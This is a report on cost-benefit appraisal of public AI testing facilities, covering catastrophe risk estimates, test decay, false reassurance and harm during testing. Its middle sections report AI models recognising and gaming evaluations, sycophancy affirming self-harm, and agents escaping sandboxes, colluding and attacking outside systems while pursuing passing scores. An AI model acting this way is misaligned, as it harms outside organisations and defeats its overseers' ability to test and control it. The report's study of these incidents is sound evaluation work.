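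HM Treasury advises appraisers to consider the risk of rare catastrophes "proportionately" and warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture it. For example, a 1% chance of losing £100 billion, with no loss otherwise, gives an expected loss of £1 billion. But an appraiser who reports the 90th-percentile loss would report zero.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Jones reports that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the risk at more than 10% before 2070. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually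 accurate predictions, was 0.38%.

The next table converts four of these estimates to a risk per decade, assuming that the risk is constant and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The last column uses the same British figures as before.

| Estimate | Risk given | Risk per decade | Share AISI must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10% before 2070 | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Ord | 10% in a century | 1.05% | 0.04% |
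| AI experts in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.9% |

The share of the risk that AISI has to remove varies more than fortyfold, but it is below 1% even on the superforecasters' estimate. In the main case of Jones's model, however, the best spending is zero when the risk is 0.05%, even before correcting the units.

These numbers are all estimates rather than measurements. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently. The estimates also concern different events. Ord and Carlsmith include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which can't be priced using a value per statistical life. All four estimates date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't account for later advances in AI.

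Medians can also mislead, because expected loss depends on the average. If nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 2.1%. An appraiser who trusts all ten equally should use 2.1%, while one with good reason to think the tenth is wrong should use 0.1%. The choice changes the facility's value by a factor of about 21.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

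The government could instead spend the money on saving lives through health care. Britain's health service has a guideline of £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, a year of life in full health. At that price, giving one person another 40 healthy years costs £0.8 million to £1.2 million, well below the £2 million used above. The £600 million for AISI could therefore save 500 to 750 people. To match that, AISI would have to remove 0.07% to 0.11% of a 1% risk of catastrophe, roughly double the 0.043% needed to break even.

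The comparison is less favourable to AISI if foreign lives count equally. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities in poor countries can save a life for roughly $5,000, so £600 million could save about 160,000 people. But counting lives worldwide also helps AISI, because a 1% risk to 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths. AISI would have to remove about 0.2% of that risk to save as many people as the charities.

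Shulman and Thornley reply that health-spending guidelines have no special authority, and that the American figure of $50,000 per healthy year became popular in the 1990s and has never been updated. At $100,000, which they say is less than inflation and growth would justify, their package is worth about $412 billion, just above its $400 billion cost. They believe many individual measures would be worth their cost even at $50,000.

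A facility can be worth funding even when cheaper alternatives exist. The alternatives matter when they compete with it for the same budget. The option with better-documented benefits then has an advantage, because doctors can count the patients they treat and AISI has no comparable count of catastrophes averted.

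## What can make the value smaller, or negative?

A facility that prevents no harm wastes its budget, and it can also do damage if its tests mislead the people who rely on them or cause harm while they run. More ordinarily, a facility loses value because tests of AI go out of date quickly.

### How fast tests wear out

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, meaning the best models score too well for it to tell them apart. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43, but the test still lost most of its usefulness within 14 months.

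METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might therefore score about the same.

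The shorter a test suite's useful life, the more it costs per year. A £12 million suite costs £8 million a year if it lasts 18 months, but £1.2 million a year if it lasts ten years. The table spreads the cost of each part of a facility over that part's assumed useful life.

| Part of the facility | Cost | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | £12 million | 18 months | £8 million |
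| Software and secure computing | £12 million | 5 years | £2.4 million |
| Recruiting and training staff | £12 million | 4 years | £3 million |
| Total | £36 million | | £13.4 million |

The total would be £24 million a year if the appraiser assumed that everything lasts as long as the questions, and £3.6 million if the appraiser assumed that everything lasts ten years.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for how much a single question helps to tell leading models apart:

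$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and $z$ is the extent to which developers or their models have already seen the question or prepared for it. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty matches ability, because a question that all models get right or all get wrong can't distinguish between them. Suppose a new question scores 1. If better models reduce $\phi$ to 0.4 and leaks raise $z$ to 0.5, its score falls to 0.2. A suite of 100 such questions is then as informative as 20 new ones.

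Secrecy can slow the leaks, though it doesn't stop models from improving. If secrecy doubled the £12 million suite's life to three years, the yearly cost would fall to £4 million. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the questions in current use but publishing how the evaluators wrote and checked them.

They also assume that replacement questions become increasingly expensive, because few experts can write problems that the best models fail. Their evidence is from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. Its workers generally earn more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That fits the assumption, but hourly pay isn't the cost of a question. Human baselines are a simpler reason to expect rising costs. If three experts each attempt a task at £100 an hour, the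 baseline costs £4,800 for a 16-hour task and £19,200 for a 64-hour one.

### Results that mislead

Some tests are faulty from the start. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks make models look worse than they are, while seeing the problems in training makes them look better, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

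Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation of a Claude model by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model so often said it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results weren't reliable evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Even without this problem, tests tend to understate the danger, because a model could behave worse than the worst behaviour testers find. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that the model had begun agreeing with users far too readily, and the model went on to affirm some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

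False reassurance arises when people trust a test result too much. In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost £500 million, and safeguards cost £60 million. Without a test, the developer would add the safeguards. The test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If the developer releases models that pass and adds safeguards to the rest, the expected loss falls from £60 million to £34.4 million.

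Now suppose the model recognises the test, which therefore catches only 20% of flaws, and nobody knows. The developer still releases any model that passes. The chance of a positive result is 12% and the chance of a missed flaw is 16%, so the expected loss in millions of pounds is

$$0.12 \times 60 + 0.16 \times 500 = 87.2$$

That is £27.2 million worse than having no test. The test does harm whenever the developer believes it catches 80% of flaws but it actually catches less than about 51%. If the developer knew the true figure was 20%, it would pay for the safeguards even after a pass, and the test would be useless but not harmful.

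False reassurance is dangerous only to people who would otherwise have been careful. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the developer would release an untested model anyway, so even the weak test would be worth £3.4 million. An appraiser therefore needs to know which precautions people might drop after a good result, such as having hospital staff check a model's work. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

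### One blind spot for everyone

When many organisations rely on the same test, they all miss the same flaws. A test that catches 80% of flaws misses 20%. If a second test is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Real tests often have weaknesses in common. If each misses a share $m$ of flaws and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

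$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 12%.

Suppose eight developers have models with the same flaw, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developers share one test, the chance that all eight models pass is 20%. If they use eight independent tests, it is about 1 in 390,000. On average, 1.6 flawed models pass in both cases, so an appraisal that values each model separately would show no difference. But eight failures at once may do far more than eight times the harm of one, because customers can't switch to a model that works.

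Defenders of sharing can reply that developers could share premises and software but have several teams write the tests. In the earlier example, one shared test cost eight developers £10 million, compared with £36 million for separate tests. Suppose £1 million of the shared test's cost was for writing the questions. A second team could write another set for £1 million, and running it on all eight models would add £4 million, bringing the total to £15 million, less than half the cost of separate testing. The second test would cost £625,000 per model, well below the £2.2 million that an independent second test was worth in the earlier example, even after allowing for its extra false alarms.

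The more developers use the same testing partner, the further its mistakes spread. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees, tests models for several leading developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during its tests, and Irregular attributes all four companies' cases to one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The mistake was in how Irregular isolated the models, not in how it scored them, so the case doesn't show that developers who share tests miss the same flaws. Sharing can also make tests more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes outside partners' test environments as more diverse than those the company could build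 alone.

### Harm during the test

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, also in an evaluation that Irregular had built.

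A more serious case that month happened in OpenAI's own evaluations. Its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

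Faulty tasks in the test contributed to the harm. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks were impossible because the test's creators had made mistakes. The agents kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

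Testing at public institutes can go wrong too. In the AISI cyber evaluation mentioned earlier, agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system for monitoring that evaluation in real time. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

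An appraisal should count such harm as a cost of testing. If AISI's work had a 1% chance each year of causing £500 million of damage, the expected cost would be £5 million a year. Adding that to its planned budget of £60 million would raise the detection rate it needs to break even in the earlier example from 48% to 52%.

The 1% is invented, and the incidents don't provide a good replacement. Anthropic found harmful activity in six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. But AISI's figure comes from one evaluation with open internet access and includes failed attempts. The comparison mainly suggests that the risk depends heavily on how evaluators set up the test.

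Some of this harm would not have happened without testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. But the incidents also revealed dangerous behaviour that developers can now try to correct. OpenAI calls its case a "warning shot". An appraiser can count what developers learned as a benefit only if they wouldn't have learned it from a better-contained test.

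### Would a shared secure facility be safer?

A shared facility could afford better controls than each developer would build alone, but a mistake there could do more damage. Suppose eight developers run their own tests, and each has a 2% yearly chance of an incident that costs £50 million. The expected harm is £8 million a year. A shared facility with better controls might run the same tests with a 4% yearly chance of an incident. If an incident still cost £50 million, the expected harm would fall to £2 million a year. But if one mistake affected several developers' tests at once and cost £200 million, the expected harm would be £8 million a year, the same as with separate testing.

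The 2026 cases don't settle the question, because they happened at a developer, a private testing company and a public institute. But they suggest that a shared facility would need to keep each client's tests separate, which would limit how far a mistake can spread, and to monitor tests live, which could have stopped some of the incidents much sooner. Bengio and colleagues say that secure infrastructure for outside testing is technically possible but that practice lags behind.

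A shared facility can also pass a warning from one developer to the others. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Constantin reports that Irregular had informed all four developers by the end of the month. The public learned more slowly, because the developers made their disclosures up to seven weeks apart. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A public facility with a legal duty to disclose incidents could inform the public sooner and more fully.

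### What developers do differently

Public testing may lead developers to do less of their own. Suppose a developer's tests catch 60% of flaws and a public institute's catch 80%, and each misses flaws independently of the other. Together they catch 92%, so the institute adds 32 percentage points. If the developer then stops testing, the institute adds only 20. If the developer's tests had caught 85% before it stopped, the institute would have made the public less safe, although the developer would have saved money.

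There is little evidence that outside testing has displaced companies' own testing. OpenAI ran its own long testing campaigns while AISI was testing its safeguards, which suggests that AISI hadn't replaced them, though OpenAI might have done even more without AISI. Anthropic's case may show a subtler kind of displacement, in which two organisations share responsibility for a test and each leaves the checking to the other. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection, and says that both companies could have checked more carefully.

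Tests can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Developers can use a good test to find their models' weaknesses, and a rising score can attract investment. The usual reply is that large developers already have plenty of internal tests, so a public test mostly informs everyone else. OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems, so developers evidently value outside tests, but this doesn't show that the problems helped OpenAI build better models sooner.

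If a public test made a risk with an expected loss of £500 million a year arrive even one week earlier, the cost would be about £9.6 million. The benefits of better AI would also arrive a week earlier, so the appraiser should count both. The concern applies more to tests of general skills, such as programming or research, than to tests of whether safeguards work, because training a model to do well on those safeguard tests should make it safer.

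### Losing independence

A company can gain by influencing how others test its model, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a test has two parts, and company A's model scores 90 and 50 on them while company B's scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, both average 70. If A persuades the testers to give the first part three-quarters of the weight, its score rises to 80 and B's falls to 65. In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, companies try harder to do this when regulators or customers rely more on the scores, so a successful public test would attract the most pressure. Esposito and Zhang don't measure how often this happens.

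METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides more direct evidence. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. The report is also unflattering to OpenAI. The influence was probably small in this case, and readers know about it only because METR was unusually open about it.

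METR may soon have several such relationships to protect. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the Claude incidents, and AISI is working out the scope of a review with it. A weakness in METR's methods could then affect all three investigations.

If developers can choose whether to give an institute access to their models, it may do more good by softening some of its findings. Suppose the findings would bring £100 million of benefits if the institute reported them all plainly. If it softens a fifth of them to stay on good terms with developers, and nobody acts on those, £20 million of the benefits are lost. But if plain reporting leads a developer whose models account for a third of the benefits to withdraw them from testing, about £33 million are lost. A law that guaranteed access would remove this reason for softening findings.

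## How is a complete appraisal put together?

To reach a single answer, an appraiser has to combine the savings, better decisions and harms from the earlier sections without counting anything twice. Governments publish rules for this, but they were written for public spending in general, not AI testing in particular.

### What official guidance requires

HM Treasury reissued the Green Book, Britain's appraisal guidance, in February 2026, and departments must follow it when they propose significant spending. The appraiser compares about five options, one of which is always business as usual, the counterfactual. For an AI testing facility, business as usual includes the tests developers would run themselves, the work of private testing firms and what public bodies would do with their existing budgets.

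The other options normally include the cheapest version that meets the government's objectives, a preferred version, and more and less ambitious variants of the preferred version. The cheapest testing facility might publish only software and questions, while a more ambitious one might add secure premises and staff who test models before release.

Most proposals that don't involve buildings or infrastructure get a ten-year horizon after the first year. Appraisers must also correct for optimism bias, their tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. They should base the correction on their organisation's past errors, but a new AI institute has few on record, so it would have to use figures from elsewhere.

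HM Treasury rules out two popular arguments for a new facility. Appraisers should normally assume that anyone who takes a new job leaves another one, so new jobs don't count as a benefit. They also shouldn't use changes in gross value added to choose between options, so they can't base the choice on the forecasts for the AI assurance industry.

The discount rate of 3.5% is under review. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3% for the first 30 years. They start from

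$$r = \delta + \mu g + R = 0.5\% + 1.25 \times 1.5\% - 0.5\% = 1.875\%$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which people value wellbeing less just because it comes later, $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and $\mu$ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. $R$ lowers the rate because the risk of rare economic disasters makes it worthwhile to save more. After comparing the result with bond yields and other evidence, Freeman and Groom round it to 2%. They add 1% for risk, because most projects bring their largest benefits when the country is doing well.

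Freeman and Groom would allow a discount rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which help most when society is in severe trouble, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A facility that prevents AI catastrophes might qualify, but HM Treasury would have to accept the case for it. Preventing £1 billion of harm in 20 years' time is worth £742 million today at 1.5%, £554 million at 3% and £503 million at 3.5%. Freeman and Groom would also abolish the separate 1.5% rate for life and health and let the money value of health rise over time instead.

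These are independent recommendations, not government policy. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes the department's formal response, which an appraiser should check before choosing a rate.

The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026) supplements the Green Book for digital projects. Its list of common benefits includes avoided losses from cyberattacks, the item closest to what an AI testing facility provides. The framework values a reduction in wrong decisions by multiplying the fall in their number by the average effect of each one on users. This works only if someone counted the wrong decisions before the project began.

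The White House budget office recently restored older editions of two circulars on appraisal. Circular A-4 covers regulations, so it would apply to a rule that made developers test their models. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes such as CAISI. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew the 2023 edition of A-4 in February 2025 and restored the 2003 edition. This replaced a single discount rate of 2% with rates of 3% and 7%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The 2003 edition also recommends break-even analysis when important benefits have no price. In April 2025 the office's director restored the 1992 edition of A-94, which has a standard rate of 7%, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

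The European Commission's 2014 guide to cost-benefit analysis has a chapter on research facilities. The guide recommends a social discount rate of 5% for the poorer member states and 3% for the rest.

### Which method measures which benefit

No single method measures everything a testing facility does, and some pairs of methods measure the same thing.

| Method | Savings to users | Better decisions | Public safety | Wider gains | Catastrophe | Overlaps with |
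|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided cost | Yes | No | No | No | No | Survey of users |
| Value of information | No | Yes | Yes | Adoption of sound AI | Only if the assumed loss includes it | Survey of the public |
| Survey of users | Yes | Their own | No | No | No | Avoided cost |
| Survey of the public | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Value of information |
| Value per statistical life | No | No | Deaths only | No | Deaths only | Value of information, if the assumed loss includes deaths |
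| Average return on research | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Avoided cost, if others reuse a method |

Break-even analysis isn't in the table because it doesn't measure a benefit.

Deaths are easy to count twice by mistake. In the earlier example, a flawed model does £500 million of harm, and a test lowers the chance of releasing one from 10% to 2%. Suppose £200 million of that harm consists of 100 deaths valued at £2 million each. The test then prevents eight expected deaths, worth £16 million. An appraiser who adds the £16 million to the test's £29.8 million value counts those deaths twice, because the £500 million already includes them.

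Surveys are more useful for checking the other methods than for adding to them. If the value of better decisions comes to £45 million a year and 28 million households say they would each pay £5, or £140 million in total, the facility isn't worth the sum of the two, £185 million. The gap is a reason to ask whether the calculation missed something the public cares about or the households exaggerated. HM Treasury would trust the survey less, because it tells appraisers to use such answers only when there is no robust evidence from what people actually do.

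The Government Digital Service recommends making one team of analysts responsible for all of a programme's benefits. This would help with AI testing, where a cyber team and an economic growth team might both count the same prevented attack as a benefit.

### A worked appraisal

A hypothetical facility costs £60 million a year. Its tests also carry a 1% yearly chance of causing £200 million of damage to outsiders, which adds an expected cost of £2 million. The facility runs a shared test suite for eight developers. Three of them would otherwise have spent £4.5 million each on their own tests, so they save £13.5 million in total. The facility also tests three releases a year from the other developers that would otherwise go untested. Each of these results is worth £29.8 million if the developer fixes whatever the test flags, which happens half the time.

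| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Facility's budget | 60.0 |
| Expected harm from testing | 2.0 |
| **Total cost** | **62.0** |
| Private spending avoided | 13.5 |
| Better release decisions | 44.7 |
| **Total benefit** | **58.2** |

The benefit-cost ratio is

$$\frac{13.5 + 0.5 \times 3 \times 29.8}{60 + 2} = 0.94$$

so measured benefits fall £3.8 million short of costs. The ratio reaches one when about 54% of results lead to action. HM Treasury calls a figure like this 54% a switching value, the point at which a changed assumption reverses the conclusion.

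The £13.5 million is the three developers' gross saving. The earlier section subtracted the shared suite's £10 million cost to get a net saving of £3.5 million, but in this appraisal the £60 million budget already includes that cost. Using the net saving here would count that cost twice and lower the ratio to 0.78.

The savings and the better decisions don't overlap, because they come from different developers. The three developers that save money would have tested anyway, so the facility doesn't improve their decisions. If the appraiser also credited each of their models with £29.8 million for better decisions, he or she would be assuming both that these developers would have tested without the facility and that they wouldn't have.

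An appraiser could treat the £13.5 million as a reduction in cost instead of a benefit. The ratio would then be 44.7 divided by 48.5, or 0.92, but the shortfall would still be £3.8 million. HM Treasury warns about the same ambiguity with carbon emissions, which some options raise and others lower. The net figure is therefore safer for comparing two appraisals, because the appraisers may have made different choices.

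The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which illustrates a correction for optimism bias.

| Change | Benefit-cost ratio | Share of results that must lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 54% |
| Four untested releases a year | 1.18 | 41% |
| Two untested releases a year | 0.70 | 81% |
| A 5% chance of a flaw instead of 10% | 0.51 | Over 100% |
| No developer would have paid for its own tests | 0.72 | 69% |
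| Budget 10% higher, benefits 20% lower | 0.68 | 80% |

The ratio of 0.72 also applies if a British appraiser leaves out the saving because the three developers are foreign. The £13.5 million saving also assumes that each developer would have needed a new test every year, at £4 million to build and £0.5 million to run. If a test lasted 18 months, building it would cost each developer about £2.67 million a year and the running cost would stay the same, so the three would save £9.5 million a year and the ratio would be 0.87.

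The discount rate hardly matters here. If costs and benefits are the same every year, it has no effect on the ratio. Suppose instead that the facility spends its full budget for two years before it tests anything, and then runs to the end of the ten-year horizon. At a rate of 3.5%, the ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.75. With the same delay, it would be 0.76 at 1.5% and 0.72 at 7%. The delay therefore lowers the ratio by 0.19, while moving from the lowest official rate to the highest lowers it by only 0.04. The rate would matter more if most of the benefit came from preventing a catastrophe decades from now.

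### More tests or more power to act?

The value of better decisions is the number of tests, multiplied by the share of tests that lead to action, multiplied by the value of each result. Raising any of the three by 10% adds about £4.5 million a year, so the best one to improve is the one that is cheapest to raise by 10%.

Suppose another £5 million a year is available, and could be spent in one of three ways, whose effects are invented here for illustration. The facility could improve its tests so that they catch 90% of flaws instead of 80%, or it could test a fourth release. Or the government could spend the money on a regulator's staff and legal powers, raising the share of results that lead to action from 50% to 75%.

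| Use of the extra £5 million | Benefits, £ million | Costs, £ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests | 64.8 | 67 | 0.97 |
| A fourth release | 73.1 | 67 | 1.09 |
| More results acted on | 80.6 | 67 | 1.20 |

Perfect tests would add slightly less value than the regulator does. They would raise the value of each result from £29.8 million to £44 million, which is worth £21.3 million a year if half of the results lead to action. With the existing tests, the regulator adds £22.4 million a year by raising the share of results acted on from half to three-quarters. The £5 million spent on the regulator pays for itself if that share rises by at least 5.6 percentage points.

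The comparison favours powers to act mainly because developers don't act on so many of the results at the start. If they already acted on every result, the regulator would add nothing and a fourth test would be worth the full £29.8 million.

New powers could also make developers less willing to cooperate. If one of the three stopped giving access, the facility would test two releases and three-quarters of the results would lead to action. Benefits would be £58.2 million, the same as before, but costs would be £5 million higher.

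A regulator can also act on the wrong results. Suppose all three results lead to action, but one concerns a minor flaw that officials mistake for a serious one. That test does £6.2 million of harm on average, as in the earlier example. The ratio on the original budget would be 1.08, compared with 1.66 if officials judged all three correctly.

A department planning an AI testing facility should put the tests and the powers to act on their results in the same proposal and appraise them together, because neither works without the other. HM Treasury gives the example of a railway's signals, which have no value apart from the track and stations, and says it is neither credible nor useful to assign them a share of the railway's benefits.

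### Benefits without a price

The facility could still be worth funding with a ratio of 0.94. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes rules that the department introduced because officials had relied too heavily on such ratios. Officials may not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a set figure, and a proposal with a ratio below one can be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. They also may not use ratios to compare proposals with different objectives, so they can't choose a road over the AI facility just because the road has a ratio of 1.5.

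These rules could let a minister justify almost anything by citing unpriced benefits, such as national security or better scientific understanding of AI models. Switching values make that harder by showing how much those benefits would have to be worth. The facility in the example is £3.8 million a year short, so its unpriced benefits must be worth at least that much, or about 14 pence a year per British household. If they had to cover the whole £62 million, they would need to be worth £2.21 per household.

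The appraiser can treat a catastrophe the same way if the £500 million loss doesn't already include it. In the earlier example, Britain faced a 1% risk that everyone would die within ten years. To cover the £3.8 million, the facility would have to remove about 1/36,000 of that risk, compared with 1/2,300 when the benefit of preventing catastrophe had to cover AISI's entire budget.

Reporting a range shows how uncertain the priced benefits are. With two untested releases a year and action on 30% of results, the ratio is 0.51. With four releases and action on 80%, it is 1.76. Reporting only 0.94 would suggest more precision than the estimate has. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, because each requires both assumptions to be low or both to be high.

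Frontier Economics' *Assessing the returns from investing in AI* (2025), which is about AI in public services, suggests sorting benefits before choosing how to present them. Appraisers can put a money value on outcomes they are confident about, test scenarios for outcomes they can name but not predict, and describe in words how a project might bring benefits nobody has thought of. For a testing facility, savings belong in the first group and prevented attacks in the second. The third might include a testing method that turns out to work in another field.

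Where the main benefit has no price, HM Treasury allows cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares how much different options cost to achieve the same kind of result. Defence proposals usually use it. If one version of the facility costs £60 million and gets 12 serious flaws fixed, each fix costs £5 million. If a £72 million version gets 16 fixed, each costs £4.5 million. The second version gets flaws fixed more cheaply, but the method can't show whether a fix is worth £4.5 million.

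Another approach is to score each option against several criteria and weight the scores. Critics object that the arithmetic hides judgement. Suppose option A scores 8 out of 10 for finding flaws and 3 for getting them fixed, while option B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, B wins by 6 to 5.5. If finding flaws gets 70% of the weight, A wins by 6.5 to 5.6. The choice of weights decides the winner here, but a reader who sees only the totals won't know that.

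HM Treasury accepts this objection and advises against simple weighting and scoring. It allows a more careful version, multi-criteria decision analysis, for narrowing a long list of options. In this method, the weight of each criterion depends on how much the options differ on it. A panel might decide that raising the share of flaws fixed from 30% to 75% matters twice as much as raising the share found from 60% to 80%, and so give the share fixed two-thirds of the weight. If the share fixed were the same for every option, it would get no weight, however important it is in general.

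Money values depend on judgement, as scores do. For example, reducing the assumed chance of a flaw from 10% to 5% lowers the ratio from 0.94 to 0.51. But later evidence can show that the 10% estimate was wrong, which it can't do for a score of 7 for public trust. An appraiser who uses scores should publish the weights and state when changing them would change the ranking. In the example, A ranks first only if finding flaws gets more than 57% of the weight.

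### What to record from the first day

Evaluators will later have to establish how many findings led to action and how many were new, and they can't reliably reconstruct either from memory. HM Treasury wants a robust evaluation plan in place before a proposal gets final approval, with the cost of evaluation included in the appraisal. It expects spending on evaluation to be higher for new and untested approaches than for established ones. The Digital and Data Benefits Framework doesn't cover how to track benefits, so the facility would need to use the Magenta Book, the government's guidance on evaluation.

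For each finding, the facility should record the date, the model version, how serious the flaw is, and what it would let an attacker do that existing tools don't. It should also record who received the finding and when. A report that reached a developer two days after release could still have led to a repair, but it couldn't have influenced the decision to release.

To show that a decision changed, the facility needs to know what the developer was planning. It could ask the developer to write down its planned release date and safeguards before seeing the results. Comparing this plan with what the developer then does gives better evidence than asking a year later whether the test was useful. The facility should also test the model again to confirm that any repair worked.

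It is harder to record which flaws would have been found without the facility. Before each test, the developer could give an independent evaluator a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. Suppose the list has 12 flaws and the facility finds 10, of which 6 are on the list. Only the other 4 are new, and the developer might have found some of those later.

The lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both sides missed. The facility found half of the developer's 12 flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the 10 it found imply a total of 20. The two sides found 16 between them, which leaves 4. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both sides tend to miss the same flaws.

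Serious findings may be too rare for an evaluation to rely on. In the worked appraisal, 17% of tests give a positive result, so a facility that runs three tests a year has a 57% chance of getting no positive results in a given year. After ten years it would have about five. If developers acted on three of those, the true rate of action could be from about 15% to 95%, too wide a range to show whether it exceeds the 54% needed to break even. Smaller findings are more common. If developers acted on 22 out of 40, the range would narrow to roughly 40% to 70%, though they may treat minor flaws differently from serious ones.

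The facility should keep records of its negative results, the models it was refused access to, the staff time each test took, and any harm or near miss during testing. An evaluator needs the negative results to calculate how often tests find a problem, and the refusals to check whether the facility's record looks good only because developers kept their riskiest models away from it.

A facility can also create a comparison group when it introduces something new. Frontier Economics points out that it is fairly easy to control who has access to a digital system and when, so a trial can measure what happens without it. A testing facility could give a new test suite to a random half of the firms that apply straight away, and to the rest six months later. The difference in how many flaws the two groups fix in those six months would show what the suite added. This would be wrong for a test that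 could reveal an urgent danger, because half of the firms would have to wait.

### Evaluations of AI testing bodies

British departments must list their planned, current and completed evaluations on the Government Evaluation Registry, so an evaluation of AISI should appear there. They must also publish business cases for projects in the government's major projects portfolio within four months of HM Treasury's approval. The evaluations of Britain's measurement laboratories are a useful model because they compare supported firms with similar unsupported firms. AISI has far fewer developers to compare, so its evaluation would have to rely more on records of individual findings.

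The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities, where firms try out AI products for factories, hospitals, farms and cities under realistic conditions, would need a different kind of evaluation. An evaluator could ask what similar testing would have cost elsewhere and how much sooner the products reached customers. Those questions suit a service that helps firms sell sound products, but they would miss most of the value of a body that looks for dangerous abilities, because its most useful result may be to delay a product's release.
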